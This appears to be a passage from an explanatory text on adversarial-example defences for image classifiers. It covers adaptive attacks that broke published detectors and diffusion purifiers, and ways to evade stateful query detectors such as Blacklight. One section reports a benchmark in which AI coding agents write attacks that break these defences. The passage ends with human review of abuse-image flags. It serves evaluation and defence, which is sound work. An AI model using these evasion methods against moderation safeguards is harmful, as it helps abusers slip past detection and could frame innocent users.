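Randomness can also mask gradients, because the slope under one random resizing may point the wrong way for the next. Attackers can get around this with expectation over transformation, the averaging method that made printed objects fool a camera from many angles. Defences that run a network many times in a row can make the gradient shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. Athalye and his co-authors avoided this by searching over different variables, chosen so that the gradient does not have to pass through all the repeated runs.

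They tried these methods on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were supposed to withstand white-box attacks, though none came with a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six completely and one partly. Two defences that transformed ImageNet photographs, one by Guo's group and one by Xie's, had 0 per cent accuracy under attack. The two defences that did not rely on masking both used adversarial training, and the new tests did not disprove the claims made for one of them, Mądry's network.

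Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs of masked gradients:

- A single-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some pictures, although it could replace them entirely.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradients find none.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

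Any of these five signs suggests that the attack is failing for technical reasons and that the defence needs a better test. Some developers have since treated the absence of all five as proof that a defence is sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that the signs do not cover every case of masking, particularly in defences that inject random noise into the network, so a defence that shows none of them may still be weak.

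### Ten detectors, and an attacker who knows about them

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods from seven papers. They began with an attacker who did not know a detector was in place, which should be the easiest case for the defence. Even then, six of the ten did much worse than their developers had believed, often because the developers had tested them only against weak attacks such as the fast gradient sign method.

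Carlini and Wagner then attacked each detector with full knowledge of it, and all ten failed. Five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images. The table shows four examples. Changes in size are changes in the perturbation's average L2 norm relative to an attack on the undefended network.

| Method and test images | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker who knows the defence |
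|---|---|---|
| Extra category for altered pictures, MNIST | 98.5% caught | Succeeds every time with a 10% larger change |
| Second network reading the classifier's inner layers, CIFAR-10 | 81% caught, with 28% false alarms | Succeeds with a 34% larger change |
| Check whether the label stays the same when random parts of the network are off, CIFAR-10 | 95% caught | Succeeds with a change about five times larger |
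| Blur over 3 by 3 pixels, MNIST | 80% of low-confidence examples lose their effect | Succeeds with no larger change |

Even after the fivefold increase, the changes to the CIFAR-10 pictures were too small to see. The detector that randomly switched off parts of the network was still the best of the ten. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on it failed because it still caught 60 per cent of the altered pictures. If they had stopped there, they would have reported a fairly strong defence. Their second attack looked for changes that fooled many random versions of the network at once, and it succeeded 98 per cent of the time.

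One detector worked because of a quirk in its test images. It looked for unusual activity in patterns that hardly appear in real pictures. In MNIST, these patterns lie mostly in the border pixels, which are nearly always black in real digits but slightly brighter after an attack. Colour photographs have no such border, and the difference disappeared on CIFAR-10.

False alarms can make a detector useless even against attackers who are unaware of it. The detector that caught 81 per cent of adversarial images also flagged 28 per cent of unaltered ones. If 1,000 of a million uploads were adversarial, it would catch 810 of them and flag about 280,000 unaltered pictures. Fewer than three flags in 1,000 would be correct, so a platform that treated a flag as a sign of guilt would almost always accuse innocent people.

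*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that combining weak detectors gave little more protection than using each one alone against an attacker who knew about them.

### What an adaptive attack tests

An ordinary test checks a defence against existing attacks, while an adaptive attack is designed by someone who has studied the defence. The tester reads the defence's description and code, works out which part the protection depends on, and forms a theory of how that part might fail. The tester then designs an attack to test the theory and revises the attack if it does not work.

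Most of the work in designing an attack goes into the objective, the number that the search tries to lower. Suppose an attacker needs a wrong label and a suspicion score below 1. He might minimise the suspicion minus the margin by which the wrong label leads. A picture with a margin of 10 and a suspicion of 3 then gets −7, while one with a margin of 1 and a suspicion of 0.5 gets −0.5. The search therefore favours the first picture, which the detector catches, over the second, which would have got through. If this attack fails, even after a long run, that isn't evidence that the defence works.

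Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that faults of this kind were common. They reported that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks had risen from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, almost all already tested this way, and circumvented every one. Under their attacks, most were no more robust than an undefended network. The developers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

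The thirteen included Xiao's network, on which random search had beaten every gradient method in Croce and Hein's tests. The network keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. If k is 1, the values 5.0 and 4.9 become 5.0 and 0, but raising the 4.9 to 5.1 changes the result to 0 and 5.1. These sudden jumps destroy the gradient without making the network's decisions more stable.

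The attacks that broke these defences were simpler than those the developers had tried, and used only known techniques. Developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Several had also combined their defence with adversarial training, but the result was less robust than adversarial training alone because the attack they used during training was too weak.

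Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined, which shows that acceptance at a leading conference is weak evidence that a defence works, even when the paper includes an adaptive test. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, so the result does not prove that every such defence fails.

### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

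So many detectors may have failed because building a robust detector is nearly as hard as building a robust classifier. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that any robust detector can be used to build a robust classifier.

In his proof, a detector is a classifier that may also reject a picture. It is robust on a picture x at distance ε if it labels x itself correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects it. The new classifier handles an uploaded picture x̂ as follows:

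1. Run the detector on x̂. If the detector gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and return the label of that picture.

Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search will find an image the detector accepts, because x itself is one and is within ε/2 of x̂. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, so its label is correct too. The classifier is therefore robust at distance ε/2 on every picture where the detector is robust at ε. Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε.

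The result gives a quick way to check claims about detectors. A detector with 90 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would imply a classifier with 90 per cent at 4/255, but the best known classifier trained without extra data reached about 79 per cent. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed, although none of the papers had claimed such a breakthrough.

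The proof ignores computing time, which is an important limit. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and changing each by up to 4/255 allows up to nine grey levels per value, so the search in step 2 could cover about 10²⁹³¹ pictures. No computer can do that, so a practical detector could exist even if no practical classifier of matching strength does. Tramèr replies that the construction needs no extra training data, and that a shortage of data seems to limit robustness more than a shortage of computing power. Nobody knows how to make a classifier robust through slow computation alone. The result is therefore a good reason to doubt a detector with spectacular figures, but it doesn't prove that the figures are wrong.

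### Diffusion purification and its shrinking figures

Diffusion purification also proved weaker than it seemed when its best-known version, DiffPure, appeared in 2022. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 70.64 per cent under its developers' own attack, compared with about 65 per cent for the best defences of other kinds. *DiffAttack* (2023) gives both figures and reports that a stronger attack cut DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88 per cent, close to what Mądry's network had achieved in 2017.

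The early tests were weak because purifiers are hard to attack using gradients. The purifier adds fresh random noise to each picture and may then run a large network hundreds of times. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that most developers therefore relied on BPDA as their strongest attack. In its simplest form, BPDA assumes that the purifier leaves the picture unchanged. Blurring and JPEG compression nearly do, but *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that diffusion purifiers noticeably alter even pictures that haven't been attacked, so the estimated gradients are poor. DiffPure's developers had used a more exact method, but its gradients depend on the accuracy of a numerical solver.

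Computing exact gradients takes a lot of memory because the attack must store the intermediate results of every step. According to *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025), tracking just five denoising steps of a 2 GB model can take 25 GB. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes a way to compute the exact gradient using the same amount of memory for any number of steps, and warns that approximations may overstate robustness.

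Later tests support that warning. In *ADBM*, DiffPure's accuracy was 90.49 per cent on unaltered pictures but 45.83 per cent under a stricter attack. In 2025, *Keep It Real* tested a weaker purifier with only nine steps, few enough to compute the full gradient. Of 64 pictures that the system had classified correctly, it got only nine (14.1 per cent) right after the attack, by the researchers' worst-case estimate. The attack took two days on two powerful processors. The researchers had abandoned an earlier attempt, which trained a network to imitate a purifier, after about 2,000 hours of processor time.

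Such demands tempt developers to stop an attack early. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tests purifiers on web-shop pages, reports that continuing the attack on 20 pages lowered one purifier's accuracy by another 2.5 percentage points and a second's by 15. The original attack on the second purifier had therefore stopped too soon. The study also raised the budget to 128/255 on ten pages, and the two purifiers were still 30 and 35 per cent accurate. At that budget an attacker can erase the page by turning every pixel the same mid-grey. Unless guessing alone would be as accurate, the attack was still missing changes that would have worked.

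New purifiers face stricter tests. *NADD* (2026) limits its purifier to 38 steps so that full gradients can be computed, and averages each gradient over 20 random draws. It also criticises an earlier purifier, GDMP, for hiding the diffusion model's gradients from the attacker, who would have them in a true white-box test.

### Letting AI agents run the test

Re-evaluating a defence well takes an expert's time, and there are far more defences than experts willing to break them. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents (language models that can write and run programs by themselves) could do this work. The agents receive a defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and must return altered versions that stay within a fixed limit on how much each picture may change. An attack succeeds if it pushes accuracy below half of the defended classifier's accuracy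 on the original pictures.

The benchmark includes 51 real defences, in the researchers' own often untidy code or in other people's versions of it, and 24 that teachers had rewritten as clear exercises. The best combination of agents broke 87 per cent of the exercises but only 37 per cent of the real defences. Claude Opus 4, the strongest single model named in the results, broke 79 per cent of the exercises and 30 per cent of the real defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke almost as many exercises, 75 per cent, but only 13 per cent of the real defences.

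In the study's preprint (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), an agent had to run each defence, make it possible to compute gradients through it, take a single gradient step, and then extend that to many steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run and 22 to yield gradients. It managed a useful single step on 13 and a full attack on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the software library TensorFlow, mainly because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version, so a defence may survive such an agent just because its code is old.

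Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They were right about any fixed program, but an agent can read the code and change its plan, and a success rate of 37 per cent is too high to dismiss. No one seems to have published a rerun with models from 2026. Coding agents have improved a great deal, so the 2025 figures probably understate what current ones can do. *Claudini*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, reports that agents devised attacks on language models that were better than those already published, but it did not test image classifiers.

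In the preprint, each attempt to break a defence cost between about 50 cents and four dollars. At that price, an operator can have agents attack a new safeguard before relying on it, but an attacker who gets the code can run the same test.

### Reading a robustness claim

These questions help to judge a published figure, or one from a company selling a detector:

- What could the attacker change, by how much, and what did he know?
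- Did the testers attack the whole system, including any cleaning step or detector, or only the classifier behind it?
- Did they design the attack for this defence, or reuse one that had broken another?
- Did they run it until further steps stopped helping? If the defence makes random choices, did they average over enough of them?
- Do the results show any of the five warning signs of masked gradients?
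- How accurate is the system on unaltered pictures, with and without the defence?
- If it rejects suspicious pictures, how many innocent ones does it reject? Carlini and Wagner ask developers to report at least the detection rate at 1 per cent false alarms.
- Do the test images resemble the ones the operator will see? Success on handwritten digits often fails to carry over to photographs.
- Would a detector's figure, at half the budget, imply a better classifier than anyone has built?
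- Has anyone other than the developers tried to break it? Outsiders need the code for a fair attempt, and for seven of the ten detection methods that Carlini and Wagner tested in 2017, the developers had not released it.

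## Protecting the whole system: query records, several detectors and human review

The defences described so far work on one picture at a time. The operator of a moderation service can also check what else people have sent, choose how much of the model's answer to return, and consult a second detector or a person before acting. These measures can slow an attack or prevent a wrong answer from leading to an accusation, but they don't make the classifier more robust.

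### Looking for runs of near-copies

A query attack sends many slightly different versions of one picture, which few honest users would do. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, therefore proposed a defence that compares each query with earlier ones from the same account and bans the account if too many are alike. An attacker can get around this by opening more accounts. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, needed an average of two accounts with Square Attack and 21 with HopSkipJump.

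*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020; final version 2022) compares queries from all accounts together. It rounds every pixel value in steps of 50 grey levels, which removes most faint changes. It then writes the values in one long row, takes every stretch of 20 neighbouring values (50 for large photographs), and computes a cryptographic hash of each stretch together with a secret random number. The top 50 hashes in numerical order become the picture's fingerprint. Blacklight flags a new query if it shares more than 25 of these hashes with any earlier query.

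A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, which form 3,053 overlapping stretches of 20. Changing one rounded value affects at most 20 stretches, less than 1 per cent, so nearly all of the fingerprint stays the same. Without the secret number, an attacker can't predict which stretches are in the fingerprint. The search is also fast. Comparing one photograph with a million others pixel by pixel took the researchers 23 minutes, whereas the time for a fingerprint search hardly depends on how many fingerprints the system has stored.

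In the 2020 tests, Blacklight detected all five attacks on four image collections, with false alarms on less than 0.1 per cent of innocent queries. On ImageNet, it detected four of the attacks after an average of two to seven queries and the Boundary Attack after 48. When it rejected every flagged query, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Blacklight has to clear its records periodically, for example once a day, but an attacker who waited for each reset would have needed about three years to succeed, even with the fastest attack.

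### A rejection is also an answer

Feng's group found a weakness in this approach. When the system rejects a query, the attacker learns that the query was too similar to an earlier one. He can use the rejections to work out how different his queries must be, and then search with larger steps. The researchers adapted six attacks to do this and tested each on 100 ImageNet pictures, against Blacklight and a similar defence, PIHA. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

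| Attack | Blacklight, ordinary attack | Blacklight, adjusted attack | PIHA, ordinary attack | PIHA, adjusted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues' score-based attack | 0 | 100 | 14 | 92 |
| Square Attack | 0 | 84 | 28 | 87 |
| HopSkipJump | 0 | 50 | 0 | 91 |
| QEBA | 0 | 50 | 0 | 96 |
| SurFree | 0 | 93 | 0 | 100 |
| Boundary Attack | 0 | 38 | 0 | 46 |

Blacklight still stopped at least half of the attempts made with three of the attacks, but an attacker can choose another that works. The extra queries cost from less than a dollar to about $18 per picture at commercial services' prices.

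An operator can respond by also flagging queries that are less alike. When Feng and colleagues tried this with Blacklight on small pictures, false alarms rose from 0.2 to 0.9 per cent, and every adjusted attack still succeeded more than 63 per cent of the time. On ten million innocent uploads, this would add 70,000 false alarms. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues derived upper limits on how many attacks such systems can detect at a given false-alarm rate.

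The operator could also hide the rejection by returning a random label. But an attacker may recognise random answers by their pattern, and an honest user who sends the same picture twice may get a wrong label. A social network could instead accept the uploads, record the series and investigate the accounts later. This would reveal less to the attacker, although none of these studies tested it.

### Adding the history of scores

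Innocent pictures can also be nearly identical, such as stills from a security camera or several photographs of the same child taken within a few seconds. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) uses the classifier's scores to try to distinguish such series from attacks. The score should vary without any pattern across a series of camera stills, but it tends to drift during an attack because each query builds on earlier answers.

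Their system first collects similar queries, using fingerprints with some added randomness. Once it has at least 15, it applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical test for values that depend on earlier ones:

Q = n(n + 2) · Σ rₖ² / (n − k)

Here n is the number of queries, and rₖ is the correlation between scores that are k queries apart. The sum runs over the gaps the operator wants to check. Suppose n is 15 and the operator checks only neighbouring scores. A correlation of 0.7 gives a Q of 8.9, which would occur by chance about 0.3 per cent of the time. A correlation of 0.2 gives a Q of 0.7, which would occur by chance 39 per cent of the time. The researchers flag a run of queries if this probability is below 2.5 per cent.

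They tested 100 runs of each kind, with 50 queries per run. The table gives the number flagged.

| Kind of run | Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | Blacklight, ImageNet | Lee and colleagues, both collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query attacks | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Unrelated photographs | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| One photograph with random noise added | 97 | 76 | 0 |
| Successive camera stills | 100 | 96 | 0 |

Blacklight's low false alarm rate in its developers' tests therefore depended on innocent users sending unrelated pictures. After Lee's group adjusted Blacklight's settings, it flagged no innocent runs but caught only 53 and 41 of the attacks.

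In a harder test, the researchers hid attack queries among thousands of innocent ones. They report an average detection rate of 1.00 and an average "false positive rate" of 0.06 on ImageNet. The abstract gives 0.06 as the maximum, but the rate for the Boundary Attack was 0.09. The paper also defines this rate in two ways, as the share of innocent queries that the system flags and as the share of flagged queries that are innocent. Under the first definition, a rate of 0.06 means 60,000 false alarms per million innocent queries. Under the second, the rate depends on how many attack queries the test contained, so a much larger share of flags would be wrong on a real platform, where attacks are rarer.

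The evidence that the system withstands adjusted attacks is also weak. Lee's group ran two of Feng's attacks against the first stage, and neither succeeded on any of the 20 pictures tested from each collection. But Lee's versions also failed completely against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng's group had reported success rates of 82 and 98 per cent. Lee's group allowed half as many queries, but Feng's successful attacks had needed only a few thousand, so Lee's versions were probably weaker. Lee's group did not test an attack designed to disguise the drift in the scores.

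Query records cannot stop an attacker who sends only one finished picture, as in a transfer attack, or who tests pictures on his own copy of the detector. They may be more useful against framing. The classifier labels the failed attempts harmless, so a run of near-copies may be the only trace the attacker leaves on the server. If the platform keeps that trace long enough, it could later help clear the victim.

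### Telling the attacker less

An operator can slow query attacks by returning labels instead of scores. In experiments by Ilyas's group, this raised the median number of queries from 11,550 to 2.7 million. If customers need scores, the service can alter them slightly to mislead attackers without changing its decisions. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen et al., 2022) reports that this kept accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 80.59 per cent after 2,500 queries by Square Attack, compared with 67.44 per cent for adversarial training. Altering scores does not protect against attacks that use only labels.

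Rate limits work best on services that return only labels and hide their scores. If each account may send 100 pictures a day, the median attack by Ilyas's group would take one account 116 days with scores and 74 years with only labels. A thousand accounts would still need 27 days with only labels. But Square Attack, which uses scores, needs a median of 11 queries when the perturbation budget is large and any wrong label is allowed, so a typical attack fits easily within one day's limit.

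Both measures work only if the attacker must use the operator's server. The operator cannot enforce a query limit on a model that runs on a user's device, and the device's owner can read the scores. Apple announced NeuralHash in August 2021, and programmers had extracted it and created the first collisions before the end of the month. After Apple cancelled its scanning plan, researchers could still extract the function from an iPhone, as Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel did.

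The details of how a detector works stay secret longer on a server but can still leak, as PhotoDNA did. Secrecy is therefore worth keeping to delay attackers, provided the system would still be acceptable if they learned how it worked.

Putting detectors on devices also creates a risk for victims of abuse. Abelson and colleagues cite Neal Krawetz, who showed that a PhotoDNA hash can be turned back into a greyscale thumbnail of 26 by 26 pixels. That can be enough to identify someone whose face fills most of the original. NeuralHash codes seem much less vulnerable because they are shorter. Someone who studies a classifier trained on abuse images may also be able to recover some of those images. Abelson and colleagues argue that the only known defence is to keep the model on a server and block suspicious sequences of queries, so large parts of such a classifier should never be on a phone.

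### What a second detector adds

Suppose a platform's detector misses 10 per cent of illicit pictures and wrongly flags one innocent picture in 1,000. The platform then adds a second detector with the same error rates. It will miss fewer illicit pictures if it flags a picture when either detector does, but it will accuse fewer innocent people if it requires both detectors to flag the picture.

The benefit depends on how often the detectors make the same mistakes. If each makes a certain error with probability p, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both make it with probability

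p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

The errors are independent when ρ = 0, and the second detector adds nothing when ρ = 1. The table compares ρ = 0 with ρ = 0.3.

| Rule | Illicit pictures missed, independent (%) | Illicit pictures missed, ρ = 0.3 (%) | False alarms per 10 million innocent pictures, independent | False alarms per 10 million innocent pictures, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 10 | 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
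| Flag if either does | 1 | 3.7 | 19,990 | 16,993 |
| Flag only if both do | 19 | 16.3 | 10 | 3,007 |

Correlation between two detectors' errors increases joint false alarms most, relative to what independence would predict, when errors are rare. If each detector wrongly flags one innocent image in a thousand, requiring both to agree would cut false alarms a thousandfold with independent errors, but only to about a third with a correlation of 0.3. An operator who multiplies the two published error rates could therefore underestimate the number of innocent people flagged by a factor of 300.

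Detectors make the same mistakes when they share training data, use similar public encoders or rely on the same faint patterns in pictures. The four detectors in Yuan's study of altered advertisements, for example, tended to fail on the same pictures. An attacker can also search for one picture that fools every detector.

Feng's group tested this by combining Blacklight with PIHA on CIFAR-10. The table gives the success rates of the adjusted attacks, in per cent.

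| Attack | Blacklight alone | PIHA alone | Both | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues' score-based attack | 99 | 83 | 81 | 82 |
| Square Attack | 93 | 99 | 95 | 92 |
| HopSkipJump | 82 | 76 | 67 | 62 |
| QEBA | 98 | 95 | 91 | 93 |
| SurFree | 81 | 67 | 63 | 54 |
| Boundary Attack | 98 | 90 | 89 | 88 |

The combined results are close to what we would expect if the defences failed independently, so correlation between their failures explains little of the poor performance. Each defence was too weak against the adjusted attacks. Combining detectors only helps if at least one of them stops a good share of attacks by itself.

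A second detector should examine something different from the first. Combining hash matching with a classifier is a promising defense against framing, because a classifier will usually still label a harmless picture as harmless after it has been altered to match a listed hash. The platform could require both detectors to flag a picture before reporting anyone, or at least send disagreements to a reviewer. Requiring both would let more illicit pictures through, so it makes sense to use a stricter rule for reporting a person than for holding back a picture. An attacker who knows both systems may still fool them together, and these studies did not measure how often this would work.

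### How much people can review

Whether a company can afford to have a person review every flag depends mainly on the number of false alarms. Abelson and colleagues report that Facebook flagged more than 20 million suspected cases of child abuse material in the United States in one year. At one minute each, checking them would take about 333,000 hours, a year's work for about 190 full-time reviewers. A company of Facebook's size can afford that, but not the 21,000 people needed to check one false alarm per 1,000 messages on the largest messaging services.

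Deciding what to do about a real case takes much longer. Abelson and colleagues estimate that only 1 to 2 per cent of child-welfare cases carry an imminent risk of serious harm, while many others need careful handling that may not involve the police. If a platform raises its threshold to reduce the workload, it will miss most of the serious cases. They complain that nobody publishes proper figures on how many reports lead to an investigation, a prosecution or a conviction. Without them, outsiders cannot tell how much good the reports do.

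Reviewers also make mistakes. If software flags 10,000 innocent pictures, each from a different person, and reviewers wrongly confirm 1 per cent of them, review protects 9,900 people. The other 100 face an accusation that may be harder to dispute because a person has confirmed it.

### The father whose account Google closed

In August 2022, The New York Times reported that a father in San Francisco had photographed his young son's swollen genitals because a nurse asked for pictures before a medical consultation. His phone copied the photos to Google's servers. Google flagged them as abuse material, closed his account and reported him. The police found that he had committed no crime, but Google refused to restore the account, even after he appealed.

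The photographs were new, so they could not have been on a list of known images, and a second hash would not have helped him. Human review did not help him either. Google told the newspaper that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the pictures. The reviewers could not see why he had taken them, and a medical photograph can look very similar to an illegal one. In such cases the reviewer needs the user's explanation, which a platform normally hears only after it has closed the account.

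His case also shows a problem with error rates based on appeals. Meta's reported false positive rate of 0.12 per cent for 2024 counts mistakes after appeals. If other companies measured errors in the same way, a user who lost his appeal would presumably count as correctly flagged, even if the police had cleared him. The error count would also miss wrongly flagged users who never appealed. If only one in ten wrongly flagged users appealed successfully, a measured rate of 0.12 per cent would mean a true rate of 1.2 per cent. Meta's figure is therefore better read as a lower limit on its error rate.

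### What review costs

Whenever a false alarm leads a reviewer to open a picture, the person who took it loses privacy. In the father's case, strangers looked at intimate photographs of a sick child. Automatic checks that remove false alarms before review protect privacy as well as saving work.

The work also harms reviewers, who must look at real abuse images as well as false alarms. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health. Hash matching can spare reviewers some of this by identifying pictures that somebody has already judged. But skipping review for every match would remove the best protection against forced matches. A platform could instead let a classifier confirm clear matches and show reviewers only the doubtful ones, at first blurred or in greyscale.

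Appeals can correct some of the remaining mistakes if a different reviewer decides each appeal and can consider medical records or a police decision. The platform also has to keep the account's contents until the appeal is over. Otherwise, a user who wins may still lose years of e-mails and family photographs.
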